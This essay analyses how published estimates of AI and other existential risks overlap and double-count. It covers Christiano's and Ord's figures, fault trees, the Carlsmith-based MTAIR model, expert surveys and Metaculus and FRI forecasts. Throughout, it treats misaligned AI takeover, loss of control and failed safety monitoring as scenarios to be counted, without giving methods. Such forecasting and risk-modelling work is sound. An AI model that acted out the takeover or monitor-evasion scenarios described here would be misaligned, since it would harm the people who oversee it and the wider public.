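One reader noticed a mismatch in the time limits of Christiano's estimates. The 11% for deadly takeovers is part of the 20%, so it covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, but the 22% for takeover has no stated limit. Dividing 11 by 22 therefore doesn't give the chance that a takeover kills most people. If Christiano thought there was a further 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people more slowly, the chance would be 14/22, or 64%, instead of 50%. The same mismatch affects the 46%, which should exclude any takeover after the ten years.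 Christiano told another reader that almost all of his takeover probability fell within that period, and that his views weren't precise enough to make the distinction.

"Irreversibly" is harder to apply. Suppose a dictatorship uses AI to control the world ten years after powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects the dictatorship to last forever would count that future in the 15%, and someone who expects it to collapse after two centuries would not, even if they agreed on everything that had happened so far.

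Christiano's 46% also includes catastrophes that AI causes only indirectly. He expects AI to speed up technological change so much that something else might kill humanity soon afterwards, and he wouldn't call that dying "from AI". A commenter pointed out that most of the 46% isn't "from AI" in this sense. An estimate of only the catastrophes due to AI would be somewhere between 22% and 46%, depending on which catastrophes one attributes to AI.

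Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Given that imprecision, an error of one or two percentage points from a badly matched time limit is negligible, but adding the headline figures would produce an error of 42 points.

### Other breakdowns in the replies

One commenter replied with a similar set of estimates: 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a good outcome and 33% for "???". These add up to 124% because doom includes takeover. The 33% is for futures that don't fit the commenter's categories well. The commenter also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse at 10%, and the odds that people would solve alignment before AI could take over the world, rather than after, at 60 to 40.

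The published figures follow if the commenter applied these estimates one after another:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Futures that fit no category | | 33% |
| Misuse, among the rest | 67% × 0.1 | 7% |
| Takeover, among those still left | 60% × 0.4 | 24% |
| Good outcome, among the same futures | 60% × 0.6 | 36% |

The four results form a partition, and doom is the 7% plus the 24%. On this reading, a catastrophe involving both misuse and takeover, such as terrorists releasing a system that then takes over, counts as misuse. Christiano would count it as a takeover, so the two takeover figures, 22% and 24%, don't measure quite the same thing. The commenter noticed that the two sets of numbers were similar and guessed that this mainly showed how little information such explicit probabilities contain.

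The commenter's residual category is larger than the doom category and may contain both good and bad futures. If half of it were bad, the total risk would be about 47% instead of 31%. That uncertainty is far larger than any error from overlap between misuse and takeover.

Another commenter multiplied the probability that society's response to AI is inadequate by the probability of doom if it is, without dividing doom into routes. The commenter put the second probability at 95% or more but was reluctant to give a number for the first. This method has no overlap to correct, but it needs a definition of "inadequate" that doesn't refer to the outcome. If an inadequate response is defined as one that fails to prevent doom, the second probability is automatically 100%, and the first is the same as the overall probability of doom.

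Nested figures can be useful if the reader divides them instead of adding them. A later commenter on Christiano's post did this with two figures that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had given on a podcast: about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Dividing the second by the first gives at least a 75% chance that doom, if it comes, means extinction by 2050. The commenter thought this much too high and compared it with 43%, the result of dividing Christiano's 20% for mass death by his 46% for a ruined future. But Christiano's 20% covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, that outcome would count towards his 20% but not as extinction by 2050. The 43% is therefore at best a rough upper limit for the comparison, as the commenter recognised.

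### Ord's table of existential risks

Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020) covers all existential risks over the next century, including those unrelated to AI. Its main entries are:

| Risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
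| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |

Ord's estimates for the individual risks add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. Ord's own total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Asteroids and other natural risks are too small to affect these figures.

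Ord's published figures don't show whether he subtracted anything for overlap. His entries add up to about two percentage points more than his total of 1 in 6, and *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes him as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". But rounding could explain the whole gap. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord mentions that he rounded the figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten. If his unrounded estimate for AI was 7.7% instead of 10%, the entries would add up to 1 in 6 without any subtraction for overlap. The total is rounded too. If the risks were independent, it would be 18%, or about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. Ord may therefore have assumed independence, subtracted an overlap or judged the total directly.

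The reading notes also describe a check that Ord recommends, which is to compare the total risk under three assumptions: that the risks are independent, as strongly correlated as possible, or as strongly anti-correlated as possible. For his table, the totals are 18%, 10% and 19% respectively. When the overlaps are unknown, the total can range from 10%, the largest single entry, to 19%, the simple sum.

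Even the greatest possible overlap would only reduce the sum from 19% to 10%. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times higher or lower, so the AI estimate alone could range from about 3% to 30%. Since that estimate is more than half of the sum, someone trying to improve the total would do better to study AI risk than the correlations.

Correlations and overlap can still affect priorities. If the risks are independent, reducing AI risk by one percentage point would lower the total by 0.91 points, while the same reduction in engineered pandemic risk would lower it by 0.85, because preventing a pandemic does less good when AI may cause a catastrophe anyway. In the online exchange mentioned earlier, Elga cited Ord's Appendix D and noted that the effect is very small when all the risks are close to zero. A commenter there calculated that the effect would reach about 24% if one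 of two risks had a survival probability of 80%.

Ord also estimates how much great-power war contributes to existential risk. According to the reading notes, he thinks the total would fall by about a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points, if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. Those points come from catastrophes involving AI, pandemics, nuclear war and so on that would not have happened without a great-power war or the threat of one. The table already counts these catastrophes under their own headings, so a separate row for war would count them twice. This is why Ord calls war a "risk factor". His estimate helps to show how much peace would be worth.

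### What Ord's entry for AI includes

The table's boundaries matter more for anyone who wants to add a separate AI estimate to it. As explained earlier, Ord doesn't specify whether "unaligned AI" includes misuse, mistakes by obedient systems or a gradual loss of control. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* sets out three ways to read the 1 in 10:

- It covers all the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
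- It covers some of them, and the rest are negligible.
- It covers some of them, and the rest are substantial but have no estimate.

MichaelA, the post's author, finds the second reading unlikely because the table includes a risk with odds of one in a billion, and Ord presumably considers AI misuse more likely than that. MichaelA thinks at least four kinds of AI failure may contribute substantially, so the third reading would be a reason to worry more than a 1 in 10 estimate warrants.

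Other entries in the table might include AI catastrophes. "Other risks from human activity" covers dystopian scenarios, and a permanent dictatorship that depends on AI surveillance would fit there as well as under AI. In the pandemics section of his 2024 talk, Ord discusses language models that help people make pathogens. That suggests he would count an AI-designed plague as an engineered pandemic, in which case his 1 in 10 for AI doesn't cover every catastrophe AI might cause. Someone who added a separate estimate for AI-assisted bioterrorism to his table would then count those plagues twice.

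Ord gave no new numbers in the talk. He repeated his estimates for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and said none had moved very far. He thought nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, while the changes in AI and pandemic risk had no clear overall direction.

### How a fault tree handles a shared failure

Christiano and Ord estimated the probabilities of whole outcomes. A fault tree instead works backwards from an outcome to the failures that could combine to produce it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The tree joins events with AND gates, which require all the events to happen, and OR gates, which require at least one.

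Suppose a misaligned takeover requires a misaligned system and a failure of the developer's safety monitoring, while catastrophic misuse requires a group that attempts it and the same monitoring failure. Suppose also that these three events are independent, with a 50% chance of a misaligned system, a 30% chance of a misuse attempt and a 20% chance of a monitoring failure. The AND gates then give takeover a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and misuse a probability of 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, as in the main worked example.

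An OR gate joins the two routes, misalignment and misuse. Adding their probabilities gives 16%, and treating them as independent gives 15.4%. Both figures are too high because the two routes depend on the same monitoring failure. Monitoring fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and 65% of those contain a misaligned system, a misuse attempt or both, so the correct figure is 130 in 1,000, or 13%.

To find this from the tree, an analyst first lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the catastrophe. There are two here:

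- A misaligned system and a monitoring failure.
- A misuse attempt and a monitoring failure.

The mixed case, in which all three failures happen, isn't a minimal combination because the first two failures are already enough, so the analyst removes it. Listing it as a third route with its own 3% would raise the simple sum from 16% to 19%.

The two remaining sets of failures still overlap, so the analyst has to add their probabilities and then subtract the chance that both occur. Both occur if there is a misaligned system, a misuse attempt and a monitoring failure, and the probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3%. Multiplying the two route probabilities instead would give only 0.6%, because it would count the 20% chance of a monitoring failure twice. The correct total is 10% + 6% − 3%, or 13%.

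The 30 futures that takeover and misuse share in the main example could arise because both routes require the same safeguard to fail. An arms race that makes both routes more likely would create a much smaller overlap, as calculated earlier.

Overlooking a shared failure can also make an estimate too low. Suppose a dangerous system must pass a company's test and a government's test, and each test misses 10% of dangerous systems. If the tests are independent, 1% get through, but if both rely on the same faulty software and miss the same systems, 10% get through. So an analyst who overlooks a shared failure may overstate the risk at an OR gate and understate it at an AND gate.

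Event trees run in the other direction, starting with one event, such as the theft of a model, and branching according to whether each safeguard works. Only one path through the tree can occur, so the probabilities of its end points can be added. This holds only within one tree, because a future with both a stolen model and a military crisis might appear in two trees with different starting events.

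### Models that stop before a total

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied fault trees to one route, in which an AI system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans and then seizes control. Their tree requires six conditions, all of which must hold:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build a system capable of it.
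- Efforts to contain the system fail.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities, so their model has no total probability. They left them out because many of the quantities are highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have required much more research.

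Anyone who assigns probabilities to the six conditions will need to allow for dependence between them. If each has a 50% chance and all are independent, the risk that all six hold is about 1.6%. If containment and goal safety always fail together, for example because a rushed project neglects both, the risk is about 3.1%.

The result also couldn't replace Christiano's 22% for takeover. Barrett and Baum assume for their paper that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so they count only cases where it leads to one. Christiano includes all takeovers in his 46%, even those that most people survive.

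### Models that compute one

The Uncertain Future, an online calculator that turned a user's answers into a forecast, computed a total and corrected it for overlap. According to *A10 Math*, part of its documentation, the calculator added the chance that a disaster had happened by a given year to the chance that someone had created AI, then subtracted the chance of both to avoid "double-counting". With a 30% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of AI, for example, the total would be 30% + 50% − 15%, or 65%. But this total is the chance of a disruption to business as usual, which includes futures where AI turns out well.

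The calculator treated the two as independent, which is doubtful because a disaster large enough to wreck the world economy would probably delay AI. Both would then be less likely to happen by the given year than independence implies, and the calculator would subtract too much for overlap.

The same program used this formula to combine nuclear and other disasters. *A8 Math* says that pretending the model ends at the first disaster gives the same answer. This is true of the total if the separate figures are net probabilities and the risks are independent.

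The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, or MTAIR, also built an interactive model that computes a total, but only for misaligned AI that seeks power. The model is based on a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the risk into six propositions. The first is that such systems will be feasible to build, and the last is that a takeover would destroy or curtail humanity's potential. Each proposition is given a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all six propositions are true. Estimates from other researchers who reviewed the report vary widely and lead to a median of about 9%.

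A single chain of conditions can't count a future twice. But in a workshop on the model, participants found that the later propositions combine very different scenarios. To judge whether misaligned systems would do great damage, they had to consider scenarios where aligned AI was already helping with defence, where early accidents had provoked a strong response, and where a misaligned system appeared too quickly for anyone to react. They then had to add up the damage across these scenarios, weighted by likelihood, which works only if each future belongs to just one scenario. A future where early accidents provoked a response and a misaligned system later appeared without warning might fit two.

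The participants also found it hard to separate takeover from structural risks, in which rapid social or technological change leads to catastrophe without any system seeking power. The model excludes structural risks, so its 9% is an estimate for one route and not a total for AI. Before adding an estimate for structural risk, someone would have to decide which of the two estimates includes the cases that involve both.

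MTAIR's model also deals with overlap between arguments. Arguments for the same risk often share assumptions, and the project's researchers warn against just counting how many support a conclusion. Their model lets users weight Carlsmith's analysis against broader considerations, such as the claim that humanity could lose its position to a more capable "second species". If Carlsmith's approach gives 9%, the broader considerations give 5%, and a user gives Carlsmith's approach three times as much weight, a simple weighted average is 8%. Adding the two figures to get 14% would be a mistake even if the arguments shared no assumptions, because both are estimates of the same catastrophe.

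### Risk models from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps six routes step by step but gives no probabilities. It analyses each route separately, although the maps have parts in common. Its scenario for a sudden loss of control includes an AI system that creates bioweapons, which also appear in the scenario for human misuse. Its cyberattack route can lead to increased international conflict, and its geopolitical route starts from an unstable international situation. The paper acknowledges that several risks may play out together in a "polycrisis", such as when an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. It doesn't assign such cases to a route, but this isn't necessary because it doesn't estimate a total probability.

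Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative and that few methods exist for assigning probabilities to scenarios. They describe a recent framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts the engineering approach to AI. Assessors trace how a system's characteristics could lead to harm, place each risk in a band instead of giving it an exact probability, and summarise the results in a report card. The categories include capabilities, domain knowledge, access to tools and areas of impact. A single catastrophe could involve all of these, for example if a system with expert knowledge of biology used laboratory equipment to start a pandemic, so the ratings are not probabilities of separate catastrophes.

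Jackson and colleagues discuss another approach, Bayesian networks, which can represent mixed cases directly. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events with arrows showing which ones affect the probability of others. In the earlier example, the monitoring failure would appear once, with arrows to both takeover and misuse, and the calculation would automatically account for their overlap. But the number of estimates needed grows quickly, since an event with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their eight combinations, and one with five causes needs 32. Jackson and colleagues note that it's difficult to get well-calibrated figures from experts. They also limit their research agenda to misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to some forms of loss of control, so it wouldn't produce a total covering every route.

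Regulators have yet to settle how AI developers should handle overlap. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that the code doesn't define the term and that experts disagree about what it means. Engineers who assess dams have more specific guidance. *Combining and Portraying Risks* (2019), from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages many of the country's large dams, has separate sections on mutually exclusive, independent and correlated events.

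## How do surveys and forecasting tournaments handle overlap?

An author working alone can make their figures fit together, as Christiano did by calling one of his an "additional" probability. Survey organisers have less control, because respondents may read the same category differently and the organisers must combine dozens of answers into one figure per category. Those group figures can fail to add up even when each respondent's answers do.

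### Five scenarios and "other"

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report the results. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability of each of these scenarios:

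- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", an essay by Christiano: several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Part 1 of the same essay: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
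- War: developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which would not otherwise have been an existential catastrophe. The proximate cause is deliberate human action.
- Misuse: someone intentionally misuses AI and so causes the catastrophe.
- Other scenarios.

Because the question is conditional on an AI catastrophe, each answer is a share of all such catastrophes. A respondent's shares should add up to 100% if no catastrophe fits two scenarios.

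Two of the definitions exclude cases covered by other scenarios. The misuse scenario leaves out catastrophes "caused by misuse in a war" that would not have occurred without developments in AI. Part 1, the slower kind of misalignment, leaves out cases where either of the more abrupt kinds, "Superintelligence" or Part 2, also occurs.

The exclusion clauses don't cover a misused system that is also misaligned. Suppose terrorists deliberately release an AI system to cause mass deaths, and the system, which has hostile goals of its own, takes over the world. This fits "Superintelligence". It also fits misuse, because the misuse clause excludes only war, and no war was involved. In the 1,000 futures, the 30 with both misuse and a misaligned takeover would still have two labels, although the 20 with both war and erosion might have only one.

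Some catastrophes may fit none of the five named scenarios. In the earlier example of two nuclear powers, automated systems misread a naval accident and a nuclear exchange follows. If the systems launch the weapons themselves, the example falls outside "war" because deliberate human action isn't the proximate cause, and it isn't misuse because nobody misused anything. A respondent could put it under "other", or under Part 1 if they thought the long transfer of decisions to machines mattered most.

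The survey's scope was also unclear. It counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in a world without AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. One of the organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Such a war would count as "other" because developments in AI did not worsen it. The share for "other" therefore depends partly on whether respondents thought of such cases.

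In the comments on the survey, the organisers acknowledged limitations "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios". They advised readers to treat the results only as an indication of which scenarios people find most plausible.

### Why medians of the parts need not add up to the whole

The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". They add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%, which looks as if respondents had left a fifth or more of the catastrophes unexplained. But even perfectly consistent answers can produce such a shortfall. Imagine three researchers who each favour a different scenario:

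| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The median does not depend on how far the highest answer is above the middle one. Each of the three researchers puts most of their probability on a route that the other two consider unlikely, so the medians leave out most of that probability.

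The real answers showed the same pattern in a milder form. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Clarke and colleagues report that the median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios ("Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like") a combined 50%. Adding the separate medians for the three scenarios gives only 30–37.5%. The 50% is the better figure for the combined share because it is the median of each respondent's own total.

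Adding the median probabilities for each route can also give too high a total, even when the routes don't overlap. Suppose three forecasters consider two routes that can't both happen. One gives them 20% and 0%, another gives 20% and 20%, and the last gives 0% and 20%. The median for each route is 20%, so the medians add up to 40%. But the forecasters' own totals are 20%, 40% and 20%, with a median of 20%.

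Means don't have this problem if everyone answers every question. In the survey they were between 15% and 18% for the five named scenarios and 25% for "other", so they add up to between 100% and 115%. A sum above 100% could mean that some respondents counted the same catastrophe under two scenarios. It could also come from missing answers, because the organisers asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Someone who skips four scenarios and gives the fifth 70% raises the mean for that scenario without lowering the others. So we can't tell from the published means how much double counting there was, though they suggest it wasn't enormous.

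### Drawing priorities from the shares

In March 2023 a reader, Maxime Riché, used the survey to compare fields of research. Riché matched each scenario to a field that would make it less likely, and calculated that improving cooperation was half as important as work on the harder kind of AI alignment. Riché compared only the size of each problem, not how easy it is to solve or how many people already work on it.

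Clarke doubted that the survey could support such conclusions, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlap, and fields don't correspond one-to-one to scenarios. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both misalignment and war less likely. Riché replied that the overlaps didn't seem large, especially between the three misalignment scenarios and the other two, and that uncertain estimates were still worth using when nothing more reliable was available. Riché mainly wanted to know whether the various fields were within a factor of ten of each other in importance.

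Riché's argument about overlap is the stronger one. In the 1,000 futures, takeovers outnumber cases of misuse by about 3.3 to 1 if all 30 shared futures count as takeovers, and by about 1.2 to 1 if they all count as misuse. The choice matters a good deal to a funder dividing a budget between the two, but neither ratio is close to 10 to 1.

Clarke's objection about fields is more serious. In the earlier example of an AI arms race, a treaty that prevented every race and lowered both risks to their level in the other futures would prevent 60 takeovers and 30 wars. If Riché's method matched cooperation only to war, it would credit the treaty with preventing at most 50 catastrophes and would miss its main benefit, the prevented takeovers. Exclusion clauses wouldn't help, because no future in that example contains both a takeover and a war.

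Shares also make it hard to track a risk over time, because they have to add up to 100%, so one can fall merely because another has risen. In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these researchers may be no less convinced than before that a sudden takeover is possible, but now think other catastrophes are more likely to happen first.

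### Shares that add up to more than 100%

The forecasting platform Metaculus also asks for shares, but anyone with an account can answer, and nobody has to answer every question. Its *Ragnarök* series defines a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Separate questions cover how likely a catastrophe is by 2100, whether a catastrophe, if there is one, will be "due to" a particular cause, and whether a catastrophe from that cause would kill at least 95% of people.

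Multiplying the total by the share for AI should give the chance of an AI catastrophe. If each catastrophe has exactly one cause, the results for all the causes should then add back up to the total. One tally of the seven shares shows why they might not:

| Cause | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|
| AI failure | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 30% |
| Biotechnology or bioengineered organisms | 27% |
| Other risks | 21% |
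| Natural pandemics | 11% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% |
| Sum | 132% |

With these shares, a 10% total would turn into 13.2% after someone had multiplied it by each share and added the results.

Later figures had the same problem. In late 2024, Tamay's *Ragnarök* question on AI was at 35%, Metaculus's question on nuclear war at 26% and Tamay's question on "other risks" at 20.6%. Around the turn of the year, the shares for climate change or geoengineering and for natural pandemics were 9% each. These five shares total 99.6%, leaving almost nothing for biotechnology and nanotechnology.

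Overlap is one possible explanation for the sum of 132%. "Due to" could refer to the initiating cause, the proximate cause or any but-for cause, so a forecaster who expects an AI system to start a nuclear war might count that war under both headings. If every forecaster did this consistently, the sum would mean that the average catastrophe had 1.32 causes, compared with 1.25 in the 1,000 futures.

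But the surplus could also arise without any overlap, because different people answer different questions, and those who worry about a particular danger may be more likely to forecast it. In late 2024, the AI question had 368 forecasters and the natural pandemics question had 72. Using medians doesn't explain the surplus, since the means were even higher, at 40.2% for AI and 30.3% for nuclear war.

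Dividing every share by 1.32 makes them add up to 100% and lowers AI's share from 34% to about 26%. This makes sense if the total exceeds 100% because forecasters were inconsistent. If it exceeds 100% because some catastrophes have two causes, 34% was already the correct share of catastrophes involving an AI failure, and dividing it understates that share.

The question's phrase "artificial intelligence failure-mode" doesn't obviously cover an AI system that works as intended and helps a terrorist design a pathogen. That catastrophe fits more naturally under biotechnology. A reader who assumes that the AI share covers every route in which AI plays a part will probably underestimate the total risk from AI.

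By June 2026, AI's share in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* had fallen to 25%, with 468 forecasters. This drop doesn't show that forecasters had become less worried about AI. If the chance of any catastrophe had risen from 10% to 14% over the same period, the chance of an AI catastrophe would have stayed at 3.5%.

### Metaculus's separate probabilities by 2100

The post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists a probability by 2100 for each of the same causes. On 24 September 2023, the probabilities were 6.16% for AI, 2.86% for nuclear war, 1.52% for biotechnology, 1.52% for other risks, 0.62% for natural pandemics, 0.02% for nanotechnology and 0.00% for climate change. These add up to 12.7%, but if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 12.2%.

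The text beside the table gives about 17% "if we assume that these events are independent". That is more than the sum of the table's figures, so it can't be right for them. The text also puts the chance of near-extinction from all causes at about 1.9%, but the table has 3.39% for AI alone. It names nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe, but the table now has AI as the most likely. Presumably the author updated the table but not the text.

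Earlier, a reader had noticed that the forecasts for the individual risks added up to about 14%, the same as the forecast on a separate question about the total, and asked whether forecasters therefore saw little room for a catastrophe from an unknown source. Metaculus replied that different people had answered each question and that its own forecast for the total was above 14%. Michael Aird (the MichaelA who examined Ord's estimates) added that the individual questions weren't mutually exclusive. If 2 of the 14 percentage points were overlap, the listed risks would cover only 12% of futures, leaving 2 points of the 14% total for risks nobody had listed. Aird still thought that a match between the sum and the total would be weak evidence against a large unknown risk.

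*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* treats the Metaculus series as parts of a single probability mass, with AI making up nearly half. Similarly, AI's 6.16% in the September 2023 table is 49% of the 12.7% sum. But forecasters who answered the direct question in late 2024 gave AI only 35%. Some of the gap may come from the year between the forecasts and from differences in how Metaculus combined the answers. Overlap also matters, because dividing by the simple sum gives AI's share of catastrophes only when the risks don't overlap.

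The same post presents its own figures so that readers can safely add them. It splits a 26.0% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe into parts of 9.1% and 16.9%. It also splits the same 26.0% by severity, into 11.7% for existential catastrophes and 14.3% for recoverable ones. Readers can check that each pair adds up to the total, but not whether the categories are as separate as the table implies.

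### A total that forecasters gave separately

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts. They forecast individual risks and also the total. Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with FRI, gives these medians for superforecasters:

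| Risk by 2100 | More than 10% of humans die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-anthropogenic (not caused by humans) | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

Both totals are higher than the sums, but this doesn't show that superforecasters saw no overlap. Overlap would push the total below the sum, but the total also includes catastrophes that aren't in any of the four rows, such as a conventional war or something nobody has thought of. The table is equally consistent with no overlap and 1.07 percentage points from these other catastrophes, or with 1.5 points of overlap and 2.57 points from them.

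The limits in the second section put the combined probability of the four listed risks between 4% and 7.98%. If one consistent person had given all the medians, unlisted catastrophes would add between 1.07 and 5.05 percentage points. A question about the chance of a catastrophe from any unlisted cause would have narrowed this range considerably.

The medians don't all come from one person, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This pattern makes the sum of the medians more trustworthy. If participants ranked in exactly the same order on every risk, one person would hold the median answer to every question, and the medians would be as consistent with each other as that person's own answers. Clarke's respondents were closer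 to the opposite case, because anyone who gave one scenario a large share had less left for the rest.

This correlation is about the forecasters, not the catastrophes. A person who is pessimistic about everything gives high probabilities for both AI catastrophe and nuclear war, whether or not they think both could happen in the same future.

The pathogen figures come from a survey that FRI ran after the tournament, which only some participants answered. FRI had left the pathogen question out of the tournament because its funders worried that discussing pathogens in detail would spread dangerous information. Among superforecasters who answered the survey, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI was 0.225%, about two fifths lower than the 0.38% for all superforecasters. Adding pathogen figures from the survey to AI figures from the whole tournament could therefore easily shift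 the sum by more than any plausible overlap between the two.

FRI's own 1.8% is the sum of 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. Adding them causes negligible error unless the two risks are strongly linked. If they were independent, the total would be 1.79%.

The gap is much wider for extinction, where the total is more than twice the sum of the listed risks. If these forecasts are taken literally, the listed risks account for less than half of the extinction risk, which is odd for a list that includes AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Rounding may be partly responsible. A commenter on FRI's announcement suspected that forecasters round their answers, and someone whose own risks added up to 0.6% might answer "1%" when asked for the total. One participant also recalled other forecasters giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent because anything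 that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Forecasters who make that mistake are unlikely to have checked their totals.

The experts' answers are even harder to add because they come from different groups. AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while FRI reports a median of 20% for a catastrophe of any kind among domain experts, who include specialists in several fields. Subtracting 12% from 20% therefore wouldn't give anyone's estimate of the risk from everything except AI.

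The tournament's nuclear question defined cause in unusual detail. Deaths from the explosions and from a nuclear winter that followed both counted. Nuclear weapons counted as a cause of an event if they met a but-for test, meaning that without their substantial involvement in the preceding year, the event would not have occurred or would have been extremely unlikely. If reasonable people still disagreed, a panel of experts would decide. The question used the term "proximate" for such a cause, but it didn't have to be the last step in the causal chain.

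If forecasters applied the same test to AI, a nuclear war that an AI system started would belong in both the AI and nuclear rows, and the sum of 7.98% would include it twice. The one-year limit would instead undercount gradual erosion. If officials spent twenty years handing decisions to automated systems and then entered a nuclear war by mistake, with no AI system involved in the final year, the war would count only as nuclear, however much the erosion had contributed.

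### Counting an event in every category it fits

Seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that each calamity on a list would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. The group's explicit rule was to count an event in every category it fits. In its example, a biological weapon that AI invents and someone uses in a third world war counts under "AI", "biological weapons" and "WW3". It would also count under "war", which is a separate category, so adding the probabilities for all the categories would count this event four times.

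The rule suits a reader who wants to know how likely AI is to be involved in a disaster of this size. The answer is 10%, and it doesn't depend on what else is on the list. But the rows add up to about 98%, which is no guide to the chance of at least one such disaster:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Add every row | 98% |
| Leave out "WW3" and "US civil war", which are wars already | 85% |
| Treat the remaining rows as independent | 61% |
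| Take the largest single row, war | 23% |

The last two lines differ by 38 percentage points. The forecasts alone don't determine where the total lies between 23% and 85%, and Samotsvety didn't ask for the total.

One of the forecasters used the sum correctly. While estimating the chance of a disaster that wasn't on the list, this person added the other probabilities and got "an EV of like ~1", meaning an expected value of about one. Adding probabilities always gives an expected number, here the average number of categories with a qualifying event over the ten years. That average could be one even if many decades had no qualifying events and a few had them in several categories at once.

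The rule was clear, but there was still confusion about what to count under AI. One forecaster explicitly included wars fought with AI. They put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%, and the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not, so about 40% overall. Another expected war largely because of superintelligence but wasn't sure whether to count wars caused by AI in the AI row. Individual answers for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. Some of that spread may come from different readings of the category, but most of it is probably real disagreement about AI.

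One category can also contain a more severe one. In a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, experts gave nuclear wars a 30% chance of killing a million people by 2100, a 10% chance of killing a billion and a 1% chance of causing extinction. Hadshar's table lists the survey's figures for superintelligent AI as 5% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction. These are presumably the same 5% of futures, since an AI system able to kill a billion people might well be able to kill everyone. The survey listed nuclear terrorism separately from nuclear war, with a 1% chance of a billion deaths, but a terrorist bomb that provoked a nuclear exchange could count under both.

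Some prediction markets avoid double counting by setting an attribution rule in advance. *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, a user-created play-money market, pays out equally to "AI" and to whichever listed disaster harms people most if AI sets off the disaster. An AI-designed plague would count half as AI and half as a pandemic, so the shares could still add up to 100%.

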